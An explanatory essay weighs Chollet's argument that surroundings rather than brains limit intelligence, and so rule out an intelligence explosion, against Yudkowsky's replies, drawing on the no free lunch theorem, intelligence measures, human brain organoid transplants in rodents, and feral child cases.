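# Is intelligence limited by environment and problems rather than by brain size?

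## The argument that surroundings, not brains, limit intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed people at such tasks could design an even better machine, which could then do the same. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter.

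The expected end point is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess engine doesn't qualify, because it is far ahead at only one task. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), requires the system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The definition includes the date because people could otherwise count as superintelligent at any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the work.

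How far a machine could surpass people depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can play it perfectly. Chess turned out to have a lot, and the world champion now loses to a program on a phone. Nobody has comparably measured the headroom in science or politics.

Many well-informed people take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set one off. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he calls this a wild claim that he did not believe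 a couple of months earlier.

Many sceptics doubt that anyone will build such a system soon. Others think a better brain would add little even if somebody built one, because what a mind can do depends mostly on its surroundings. Surroundings here means everything outside the brain that thinking draws on, including the body, upbringing, language, other people, tools, stored knowledge and the problems available to solve.

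### Chollet's five steps

The best-known statement of this view is François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet was then an AI researcher at Google, known for the deep learning library Keras. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet's core argument has five steps.

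1. Intelligence exists only relative to problems. An octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human. Chollet backs this with the no free lunch theorem, the result that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, each counted equally.
2. A mind needs the right body and the right upbringing. Children who grow up without human company, Chollet wrote, do not develop human intelligence.
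3. Most human ability sits in civilisation. A scientist who makes a breakthrough leans on computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation, and the part that happens inside the scientist's own head may matter no more than one transistor on a chip.
4. Surroundings are the present bottleneck, meaning the input whose shortage holds back the result, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few hard problems. People today are better off, but Chollet saw no sign that their opportunities have overtaken their brains.
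5. So a better brain alone would achieve little. Speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output if the rest of the line stays as it was.

We will call the last two steps together the critique. It holds that surroundings, not brains, now limit intelligence, so a better brain alone would add little. As direct support, Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve the world's great unsolved problems or take over the world.

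The critique could be false even if the first three steps are true. They establish that thinking needs surroundings, which hardly anyone denies. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical voice in the field, including himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks problem-solving can go on independently of its situation. But thinking can need surroundings without being limited by a lack of them, just as a fire needs oxygen but, in an ordinary room, dies when the wood runs out. Yudkowsky similarly argues that any mind needs some experience to get from general ability to a specific skill, but that this leaves open whether it needs three days or three decades.

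The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that surroundings are the bottleneck. This is a factual claim about the present world, so no general truth about minds can settle it.

This step in the argument matters most for an intelligence explosion when it is applied to AI research. Chollet wrote in 2017 that "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Nobody could test that then, but by late 2026 there is some evidence. According to the philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. If thinking had never been scarce in AI research, a large new supply of machine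 thinking should not have sped it up. However, the surroundings changed too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and METR's attribution to AI is a judgement about how much each factor contributed.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that such gains add up to an explosion. In a 2026 note, Narayanan points to software engineering, where AI now writes practically all the code at many companies, but teams ship products only moderately faster and whether users are better off remains unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over all work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the work in between, which is hard to write down but still essential. Those people are part of the AI's surroundings, so this is another version of the bottleneck step. Training data is another possible bottleneck, but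 Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that a deliberate search for data shortages severe enough to stop an explosion found only ones that would slow it down.

Chollet's essay also argued that civilisation already improves its own problem-solving, and that this improvement has been linear. He said physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world GDP refutes the idea that self-improving systems can only grow linearly. The entrepreneur Flo Crivello makes the same reply in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, using output per head to remove the effect of population growth. But GDP doesn't measure discoveries, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science. He blamed human bureaucracies, and thought a single unified agent would not have that trouble. This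 is the weakest part of his reply, because he asserts it without much argument. The linear record also helps Chollet less than it seems to. Physics gained more physicists in the twentieth century, but they had the same kind of brain as before and had to coordinate by talking and writing, so the record doesn't show what better brains could do.

### What Chollet has written since

Two years after the essay, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a now influential definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, discusses it in a friendly way, with some criticism. Under Chollet's definition, surroundings supply the experience, but the efficiency belongs to the learner, so it makes sense again to ask whether one brain is better than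 another.

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes human cognition as "extreme generalization", the ability to handle unfamiliar situations with little or no new data. He gives the example of landing a rocket on the Moon. People can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few trials, while a neural network trained by trial and error might need millions. This seems at odds with his claim that human intelligence specialises in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky had argued against that claim in 2017 by pointing out that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't.

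The most recent statement of the argument is a series of posts Chollet wrote in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes at length in his newsletter, Noahpinion. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," Chollet wrote. He said gaining intelligence is closer to making a ball rounder than to making a tower taller, which is how people imagine it. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing hardly matters. He granted that clever humans are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these through tools.

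The argument in the 2017 essay was that a better brain would run out of surroundings to use. The newer argument, in the posts, is that a brain couldn't be much better than ours, because human learning is already close to the best possible. Either argument could be right while the other is wrong. For example, evidence that a brain does badly in poor surroundings has no bearing on whether human learning is close to the best possible.

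In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell objects to the remark about tools. Towell argues that a notebook adds storage, but a person who writes down 500 variables still has to think about them roughly seven at a time, and misses any pattern that only shows up when all 500 are in view. Chollet could answer that tools do more than store things. A scientist with a statistics program can fit a model to all 500 variables at once. But then the program is doing the part the scientist can't, and if the program gets good enough, "a human with tools" begins to mean a human who owns an AI.

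These views do not make Chollet an opponent of powerful AI. The Decoder reports that his lab, Ndea, aims to build inventive AI that would accelerate scientific progress. That is consistent with his 2017 essay, in which he expected future AIs to contribute to civilisation much as people do but denied that they would outpace it.

### The case for headroom

People who expect abilities far above the human level usually start by comparing humans with chimpanzees. By Yudkowsky's figure, the two species share 95% of their genetic material, and the human brain is roughly three times as large. The first three steps of the argument apply to chimpanzees about as well as to people. A chimpanzee's intelligence suits a chimpanzee's problems, it needs a mother and a troop to grow up in, and it depends on the forest around it. Yet humans, a related species with a bigger and differently organised brain, built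 rockets. Yudkowsky therefore asks of every argument against superhuman intelligence why it doesn't also rule out humans.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees seems decisive against the general form of Chollet's argument. If dependence on surroundings were enough to cap intelligence, the cap should have applied a few million years ago. The comparison is much weaker as a measure of how much a better brain adds, because humans have both better brains than chimpanzees and cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Getting to the Moon, for example, required both. A defender of headroom can reply that chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate a culture and have accumulated very little, so the difference in brains probably explains much of the difference in culture. That reply is plausible, but it gives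 up the idea that a brain achieves great things on its own.

Chollet treats the most gifted humans as a sign of where the limit on intelligence lies. Yudkowsky answers that all humans are like cars of the same make and model with slightly different ornaments, so the fastest of them can't show how fast a vehicle could go. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses, with some doubts, a related argument that much of the variation among people may come from harmful mutations. On this argument, the variation is like the effect of breaking random parts of a machine, which often makes it worse but doesn't show how hard it would be to build a better one.

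Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three ways a machine could far surpass humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly cleverer, somewhat as a human is cleverer than a chimpanzee. People who argue about "superintelligence" often have only one of these in mind, and frequently different ones.

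Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI ..." That qualifier matters because most of their case concerns quantity. They multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. Over ten years, that growth would multiply computing power by ten billion, hypothetically enough to run, for each AI that can run today, more AIs than there are people alive. They don't treat the trend as guaranteed or expect an all-powerful machine. They note that if every further step in ability takes exponentially more computing, even exponential growth in computing yields slow progress.

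### Size, speed, software and copies

"A better brain" can mean at least four things: a bigger brain, a faster one, one with better software (a better way of learning and reasoning on the same machinery), or more copies of the same brain. The critique is often aimed at all four at once, but it is stronger against some than others.

The popular version of the debate is about size. Chollet argued that bigger or smarter systems have trouble coordinating their parts. Yudkowsky instead cites the fossil record, which shows that human ancestors kept evolving larger brains over the last few million years. Because brains use a lot of energy, he infers that extra brain tissue became increasingly useful over that period, presumably because the software was improving too. This evidence covers brains only up to the present human size, so it doesn't show whether the gains would continue beyond it.

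The critique is stronger when applied to speed. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for bacteria to grow. Mathematics and programming involve little waiting, so the same speed-up could help far more there than in a biology laboratory.

Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where the possible gains shrink as the ball nears a perfect sphere. He is arguing about software. If human learning is already close to optimal, better software can improve on it only slightly. However, his claim concerns how efficiently a mind learns from experience and does not address the number of minds.

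Crivello observes that once somebody has built one capable AI, they can easily make a million copies, which is not possible with a very clever human. Smith builds on this point in Noahpinion, where he expects large gains in productivity even if individual intelligence has hit diminishing returns, because more data centres mean more workers and computers can take in far more data than people can. In 2017, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet's essay that intelligence alone seldom gives a person great influence, but he argued that a simulated population of average humans would still speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

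Running more copies of a mind may not add much intelligence, since human minds often combine poorly. In Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov alone beat thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine badly when speech is their only link. The game is weak evidence, because it was a single game and a large forum is probably a poor way to pool chess skill. Digital minds would have better links in any case. Genewein and colleagues write that an AI can copy everything it has learned without loss and its copies can share experience directly, and that these advantages grow with more computing.

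Chollet's third step creates a difficulty for his argument here. If civilisation gets its power from very many minds that share tools and stored knowledge, then a million AI copies with a common memory look more like a civilisation than one gifted individual, and it would be wrong to compare them with a person of high IQ.

### An illustration with two inputs

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see what kind of evidence could settle the dispute. It is only an illustration, because nobody can measure a brain or its surroundings on a single scale, and its formulas are as simple as the example allows.

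Let B be the quality of the brain and E the quality of the surroundings, with both equal to 100 for an ordinary adult today. Two ways they might combine are a strict ceiling and mutual support. Under a strict ceiling, which is the critique in its pure form, output is min(B, E), the smaller of the two. Under mutual support, output is √(B × E), so each input makes the other more valuable, and more of either always helps somewhat.

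| Case | B | E | Strict ceiling | Mutual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult today | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary brain, almost no surroundings | 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Better brain, almost no surroundings | 200 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Better brain, today's surroundings | 200 | 100 | 100 | 141 |

The second row could describe a child who grew up in isolation. Output falls from 100 to 1 under one formula and to 10 under the other, so such a child's failure to learn to speak fits the critique and its opposite about equally well. The third row doesn't help decide between them either, since a genius alone in the jungle does badly under both formulas. Only the last row shows how the formulas differ on the value of a better brain in the world as it is. There, the surroundings stay the same while the brain improves, and output either stays at 100 or rises to 141.

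The same holds for real cases. Depriving a normal brain of its surroundings shows that surroundings matter. Testing whether brains still matter requires changing the brain while keeping the surroundings the same, which is very hard to do with human beings.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. If surroundings set a strict ceiling, AI would advance no faster than before. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, a little above the factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) that mutual support would give. He also guesses that making the computers 1,000 times faster, without changing the researchers, would speed progress up by a factor of 5 at most. In his view, then, AI research is limited more by thought than by equipment. These guesses prove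 nothing, but they indicate the size of the disagreement, since Chollet's position implies that faster brains would speed progress up by a factor close to 1.

The table leaves out a third possibility, perhaps the most important, which is that a better brain can improve its own surroundings by writing the missing textbook or inventing the instrument it lacks. Yudkowsky concedes that bottlenecks appear, but argues that smart agents work to get around them and often succeed, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200.

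Even under the strict ceiling, the formula that favours Chollet, a better brain eventually produces more if minds put a tenth of their output each year into improving their surroundings. If E starts at 100, a brain of 200 produces 100 in the first year, the same as an ordinary brain. Its surroundings then improve to 110 and 121, and its output rises with them until, after eight years, it reaches its own limit of 200, twice the output of the ordinary brain. The ordinary brain improves its surroundings too, but its output stays at 100 because that is its limit.

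If E starts at 50 instead, even ordinary brains have surroundings too poor to use them fully, which is closer to Chollet's view of the present. The two minds then stay level for eight years, and the better one pulls ahead only in the ninth. The delay disappears if improving the surroundings depends directly on brain quality, for instance because a cleverer engineer designs better tools from the same parts. Chollet would say that toolmaking is another task with its own ceiling, while Yudkowsky would say that it is exactly the kind of task brains are for.

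How long each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the feedback loop in AI research mathematically and shows that growth can approach a vertical line only if the time per round rapidly shrinks towards zero. That time might shrink a great deal if a round consists of rewriting a program, but a round that includes building a chip factory must allow time for physical steps such as concrete setting.

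## A human brain in an octopus's body, and whether intelligence can be general

In a 2017 essay, Chollet illustrates the claim that intelligence exists only relative to particular problems by imagining a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He asks whether it would learn to use eight limbs, and whether it would survive past a few days. He plainly doubts it, because a human brain comes wired for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that turns. He thinks a baby needs this wiring to start controlling a human body, but it would be wrong for an octopus's body.

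Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily capable. The thought experiment is too weak to support these conclusions. It keeps the brain and changes the body, so a failure would show only that surroundings matter, as with the isolated child. The survival test is also unfair, since a newborn human left alone in its own body would die within a few days too.

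In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky grants that the part of the brain that controls movement may be highly specialised, but he doubts that this matters. He expects that adults operating a strange octopus-like robot from a console would do better with deliberate learning than with their built-in motor skills. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did. The dispute is about this capacity for deliberate learning, which Chollet's newborn lacks.

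### Human brain tissue in rats and mice

Nobody has moved a whole human brain into another animal, but a Stanford laboratory led by the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca has put living human brain tissue into rodents for medical research. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) lists schizophrenia, epilepsy, profound autism and cerebral palsy among the conditions the work should help explain.

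In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew organoids, small clusters of brain tissue, from human stem cells. They implanted these in rats three to seven days old, in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months and formed working connections with the rats' brains. When the researchers flicked a rat's whiskers, about 54% of the neurons they had identified as human fired more.

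They then tested whether the human cells could influence behaviour. The cells carried a light-sensitive protein, so blue light from an optical fibre activated them and red light did not. A rat got water if it licked during the blue light, but not during the red. After 15 days, eight of nine rats had learned to lick for blue. None of the nine control rats, whose human cells lacked the protein, did.

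A rat's brain can act on signals from human tissue, but The Day's *Stanford scientists grow human brain cells in rats* (2022) reports that rats with this tissue were no smarter than other rats and had no better memories. A later review, *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, notes that they also matched ordinary rats in tests of exploring an open space, recognising new objects and learning to fear a stimulus. When another team put human tissue in a frontal region of the mouse brain, the mice showed a stronger fear response, which does not suggest greater intelligence.

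In September 2026, Konstantin Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues came closer to replacing a brain. Cottier reports in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds to form active neural circuits* that they deleted a gene in mouse embryos, so that the mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. The researchers put four organoids of about 100,000 neurons each into the empty space in each mouse, and within months these grew to about four million neurons in total. Farahany and Seth (2026) add in *Xenocortical mice* that human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume in the seven animals measured. One of the two served unpaid on the study's outside advisory board.

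The researchers compared these mice with normal mice and with mice that had lost their cortex and received no graft. One test was a Y-shaped maze, in which a mouse does well if it remembers where it has already been. Normal mice and mice with human tissue did better than chance, while mice without a cortex did not. But in a test of linking two events separated by a short gap, the grafted mice did as badly as the mice without a cortex. According to the study, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the grafted animals' spontaneous behaviour fell between that of the other two groups and was distinct from both.

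The maze result is weak evidence against Chollet's intuition, since human tissue seems to have restored a little memory in a body very different from ours. But a mouse, unlike an octopus, is a mammal with its own cortex, and the rest of the mouse's brain was still there to run its body. The geneticist Alysson Muotri, who was not involved, told Cottier that it is hard to separate what the human neurons do from what the rodent neurons do.

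Farahany and Seth found nothing to suggest that the mice can do anything ordinary mice can't, but this doesn't support the critique either. Four million neurons is about one four-thousandth of the number in a human cortex. Their activity resembled that of a human foetus in mid-pregnancy, which Farahany and Seth compare to an orchestra tuning up. We shouldn't expect human thought from so little tissue at so early a stage, whatever body it is in.

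### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet wrote that "we know for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem that there is no general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997.

Wolpert and Macready's theorem is about searching for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite list of points, trying one point at a time. You might try points near your best result so far, pick points at random, or stay near your worst result. They proved that all these methods do equally well on average over every possible function, if each function counts equally and you never try the same point twice. After any given number of tries, every method is equally likely to have found any given list of values.

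Wolpert had published a related result about prediction in 1996, and a coin-toss version of it is easy to check by hand. Three tosses of a coin can produce eight sequences. Whatever the first two tosses are, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so every rule for predicting the third toss from the first two is right in exactly four of the eight.

Laplace's rule of succession is one attempt to do better. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any tosses and 3/4 after two heads. The rule follows from assuming that the coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, the eight sequences are no longer equally likely.

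| Sequence | Laplace's chance of heads on third toss | Weight if all sequences count equally | Weight if the coin has an unknown fixed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| HHT | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| HTH | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| HTT | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| THH | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| THT | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| TTH | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| TTT | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Someone who bets on whichever side the rule favours, and guesses when it favours neither, is right half the time with the equal weights. The weights in the last column describe a different world, where the same person using the same rule is right two thirds of the time.

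Laplace's rule does slightly worse than always answering "50%" in the patternless world, because it is too confident there. Yudkowsky comments that this may not be a free lunch, "but it's not all that expensive". Measured by squared error, where lower is better, always answering "50%" scores 0.25 in both worlds, while Laplace's rule scores about 0.28 in the patternless world and 0.21 in the other.

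### Why the theorem hardly applies to our world

The theorem assumes that all problems count equally, which amounts to assuming a world with almost no patterns. There are 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 coin tosses, but fewer than 2^900 computer programs shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one sequence in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, can be produced by a program more than 10% shorter than the sequence itself. If every sequence counts equally, the few with a pattern worth learning hardly affect the average.

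In our world, by contrast, objects keep falling, and an electron measured tomorrow has the same charge as one measured today. Yudkowsky argues that people can function on the Moon because patterns they learned on Earth still hold there. He agrees that people would do badly in a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past, but that has no practical bearing on what AI could do in ours. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as calling the theorem trivial and saying that to use it for claims about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

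I think they are right about this. The theorem also implies that a human does no better than an octopus, or than random guessing, when averaged over all possible problems. Since people can still do things octopuses can't, such as building submarines, equality on that average can't be what limits a mind in practice.

Yudkowsky instead offers a rough ranking of predictors by generality. The least general is a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for a coin with that bias but useless for most others. Laplace's rule learns how often any coin lands heads, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does nearly as well on the 73% coin as the rule made for it. A person can also notice that HTTHTTHTTHTT repeats every three tosses and soon predict each toss almost with certainty, whereas Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every toss.

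Solomonoff induction, at the top, is an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computing power, but it could learn any pattern whose program is much shorter than the data.

Chollet is partly right, because a learner with no assumptions learns nothing. If you start by believing that all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, after a thousand heads in a row you must still give tails an even chance on the next toss. Every mind that learns, human or artificial, therefore depends on assumptions that suit some worlds and not others, so none can be completely general.

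How much that matters depends on how easily evidence can change the assumptions. Yudkowsky suggests that the brain's control of movement might be like the fixed 73% rule, in which case a human brain would never learn to control an octopus's arms. Or it might be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That version also begins at 73%, but it adjusts its forecast with each toss. After 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, its forecast falls to about 13%, and it keeps falling with more tosses. We would need experiments on brains to find out which comparison is closer to the truth, since the theorem has no bearing on it.

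### Two ways to score general intelligence

If some minds are more general than others, it should be possible to measure by how much. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that replaces the theorem's equal weights with weights that favour simple worlds:

score of an agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

An environment here is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards and that a computer program could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score. An agent scores well by earning high rewards in many environments, especially simple ones.

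The main objection is that K depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. A toy example with invented numbers shows how the choice of machine could change which animal scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a reef and a city. An octopus earns 0.9 on the reef and 0 in the city, while a human earns 0.2 and 0.9. On a machine where the reef takes 2 bits to describe and the city 4, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the octopus scores about 0.23 and the human about 0.11. On a machine where the reef takes 4 bits and the city 2, the octopus scores about 0.06 and the human about 0.24.

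One could defend the score by pointing out that a program can translate between any two machines, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But the translator can be long, and because the weights halve with every extra bit, a long translator can overturn any ranking. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that an agent that is optimal on one version of the score can come close to the bottom on another, given a suitable choice of reference machine. Anyone who uses the score has to argue that their machine is a sensible one, because the mathematics doesn't determine which machines are sensible.

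Chollet's 2019 paper objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all, because its makers can buy performance with built-in knowledge or with huge amounts of practice. His own measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, takes each task in some chosen range and compares how hard it is to generalise to with what the learner started from. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

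If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent on this measure. A program gets little credit if its makers wrote the winning strategy into it. Chollet has since built tests around this idea, some of which use unfamiliar games.

The range of tasks is again a choice, and Chollet openly recommends tasks close to what humans do. He also recommends comparing systems that start with similar built-in knowledge. These recommendations fit his view that intelligence is always relative to a set of problems, but they are a large retreat from saying there is nothing general to measure.

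The same machine can score high on one measure and low on the other. A program that has practised for the equivalent of thousands of years may earn rewards no human could and still be a slow learner. This matters to the dispute about superintelligence because a limit on Chollet's measure would not limit what a system can do. Even if human learning were already nearly as efficient as possible, a less efficient learner with vastly more experience could still become far more capable.

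### Intelligence as something shared with the surroundings

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the search for a single score is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give a very different number. The reference machine problem is a precise example of this.

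Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with failures few people would make. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no human can see. They argue that such mistakes don't prove AI lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody takes that as proof that people lack it. They also list places where human plans quickly fail, including the deep sea, the Earth's crust and the centre of a star.

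They therefore expect systems with very uneven abilities rather than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They think people will probably stay better at some things as long as AI is built differently from us. They could be right, but unevenness implies little about how strong AI's abilities will be. A system could be far better than every human at physics, programming and persuasion and still lose to a child at some odd task. Comparing two minds also doesn't always require choosing how to weight different tasks, because a mind that does better at every task on the list comes out ahead under any weighting.

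Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence belongs to an agent and its context together, not to the agent alone. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and compare it to a circuit's disposition to light a bulb. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit.

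Barack and Jaegle's main example involves three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is in Manhattan with no navigation aids, and eventually reaches the museum he is looking for because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there efficiently. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid, and can only wander. Since the men are otherwise alike, Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to the man together with his streets or his notebook.

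An obvious objection, which they call profound, is that needing something doesn't make it part of you. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. They answer that we should exclude anything that every kind of task requires. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and arithmetic as well as for navigation, so oxygen doesn't count, but the street grid does. This seems somewhat arbitrary to me, and they admit the test won't settle every case.

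Suppose they are right anyway. They infer that comparing the intelligence of different agents in different contexts is ill-posed, which would make "smarter than a human" a confused phrase. But the critique depends on comparing different agents in the same context, and Barack and Jaegle accept that such agents perform differently. One of their footnotes gives an example in which a person whose brain worked better would navigate the same woods better. They remark that without his illness, Wotto could have learned to find his way by a bent twig or the angle of the sun.

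### Where a real ceiling would come from

None of these theories puts a limit on how capable a system can be, but the coin example does contain one. If a coin has an unknown fixed bias and you have seen two tosses, no mind of any size can predict the third correctly more than two thirds of the time on average. Laplace's rule already reaches that limit, so a bigger brain would not help with this problem.

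More data helps only up to a point. Someone who knows for certain that a coin lands heads 73% of the time will still mispredict about 27% of tosses. Cases like this support Chollet's argument, because a lack of evidence rather than poor reasoning limits the predictions.

Laplace's rule treats the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT in much the same way. It settles on a one-third chance of heads, is wrong about a third of the time, and can't detect that the remaining errors come from a pattern it can't represent. A person with the same data makes almost no errors. People may be in the same position as the rule with share prices, the weather or protein folding. What looks like noise to them could be noise or a pattern that a better learner would find, and they can't tell which from their own errors.

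In theory, once a reference machine is fixed, some agent has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, and Hutter has described that agent mathematically. It would need unlimited computing power, so real machines can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues, whose team includes Legg and Hutter, call this endpoint Universal AI. The theory does not establish how far below it humans are.

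## Children who grew up without human company

Chollet supports his claim that a mind needs the right upbringing by citing feral children, who lived from an early age with little or no human contact. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, Chollet admits that the evidence is scarce but writes that such children "become effectively animals" and can no longer learn language or human behaviour when they return to civilisation.

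Evidence is scarce because researchers are not allowed to isolate children as an experiment, so they have only a few accidents, crimes and legends to draw on.

### Victor, Genie and the wolf girls

Victor of Aveyron is the best documented of the early cases. People in southern France had seen a boy living in the woods since about 1795. They caught him several times, but he kept escaping until 1800, when he was probably about twelve. He could not speak. A young physician, Jean Marc Gaspard Itard, named him Victor and taught him for five years, borrowing methods used to teach deaf children.

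A Victorian magazine article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online describes some of the lessons. Itard drew keys, scissors and other objects on a blackboard, hung the real ones under the drawings, then mixed them up and had Victor put them back in order. This did not go very well. Victor soon learned to match objects with pieces of coloured paper, but he lost his temper as the tasks grew more numerous and complicated.

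Itard was hopeful in his first report, which appeared in English in 1802 as *An historical account of the discovery and education of a savage man*. By his second report he had concluded that Victor would never learn to speak, and that some effects of long isolation in early childhood are irreversible. Victor died in Paris in 1828, aged about 40.

Genie (a pseudonym) was born in California in 1957. When she was about 20 months old, her father began keeping her in a locked room, almost always strapped to a child's toilet or bound in a crib. He forbade anyone to interact with her and left her severely malnourished. The authorities took over her care in 1970, when she was 13. She then learned many words, but only fragments of English grammar.

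The most famous case, that of Amala and Kamala, is mostly false. Joseph Singh, who ran an orphanage in Bengal, claimed to have rescued the two girls from a wolves' den in 1920. He described them walking on all fours, eating raw meat and howling at night. In an earlier version, a man living in the jungle had handed them over. The French surgeon Serge Aroles later searched the archives and found that the girls were real but the wolf story was false. According to Aroles, Singh wrote his supposedly daily diary years after Kamala died, and posed two other girls for the photographs in 1937. Aroles also concluded that Kamala had Rett syndrome, a disorder of brain development that can take away speech and normal walking.

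Aroles reviewed every report of a feral child he could find from 1304 to 1954 and accepted only one as genuine, that of a girl known as Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc. By his account, she lived wild in French forests from age nine to nineteen, until villagers captured her in 1731, and learned to read and write as an adult. Some scholars think her story is partly or wholly fiction too. If it is true, ten years without society did not turn her into an animal. But she had spent her first nine years among people, so her case doesn't contradict Chollet's claim about children isolated from the start.

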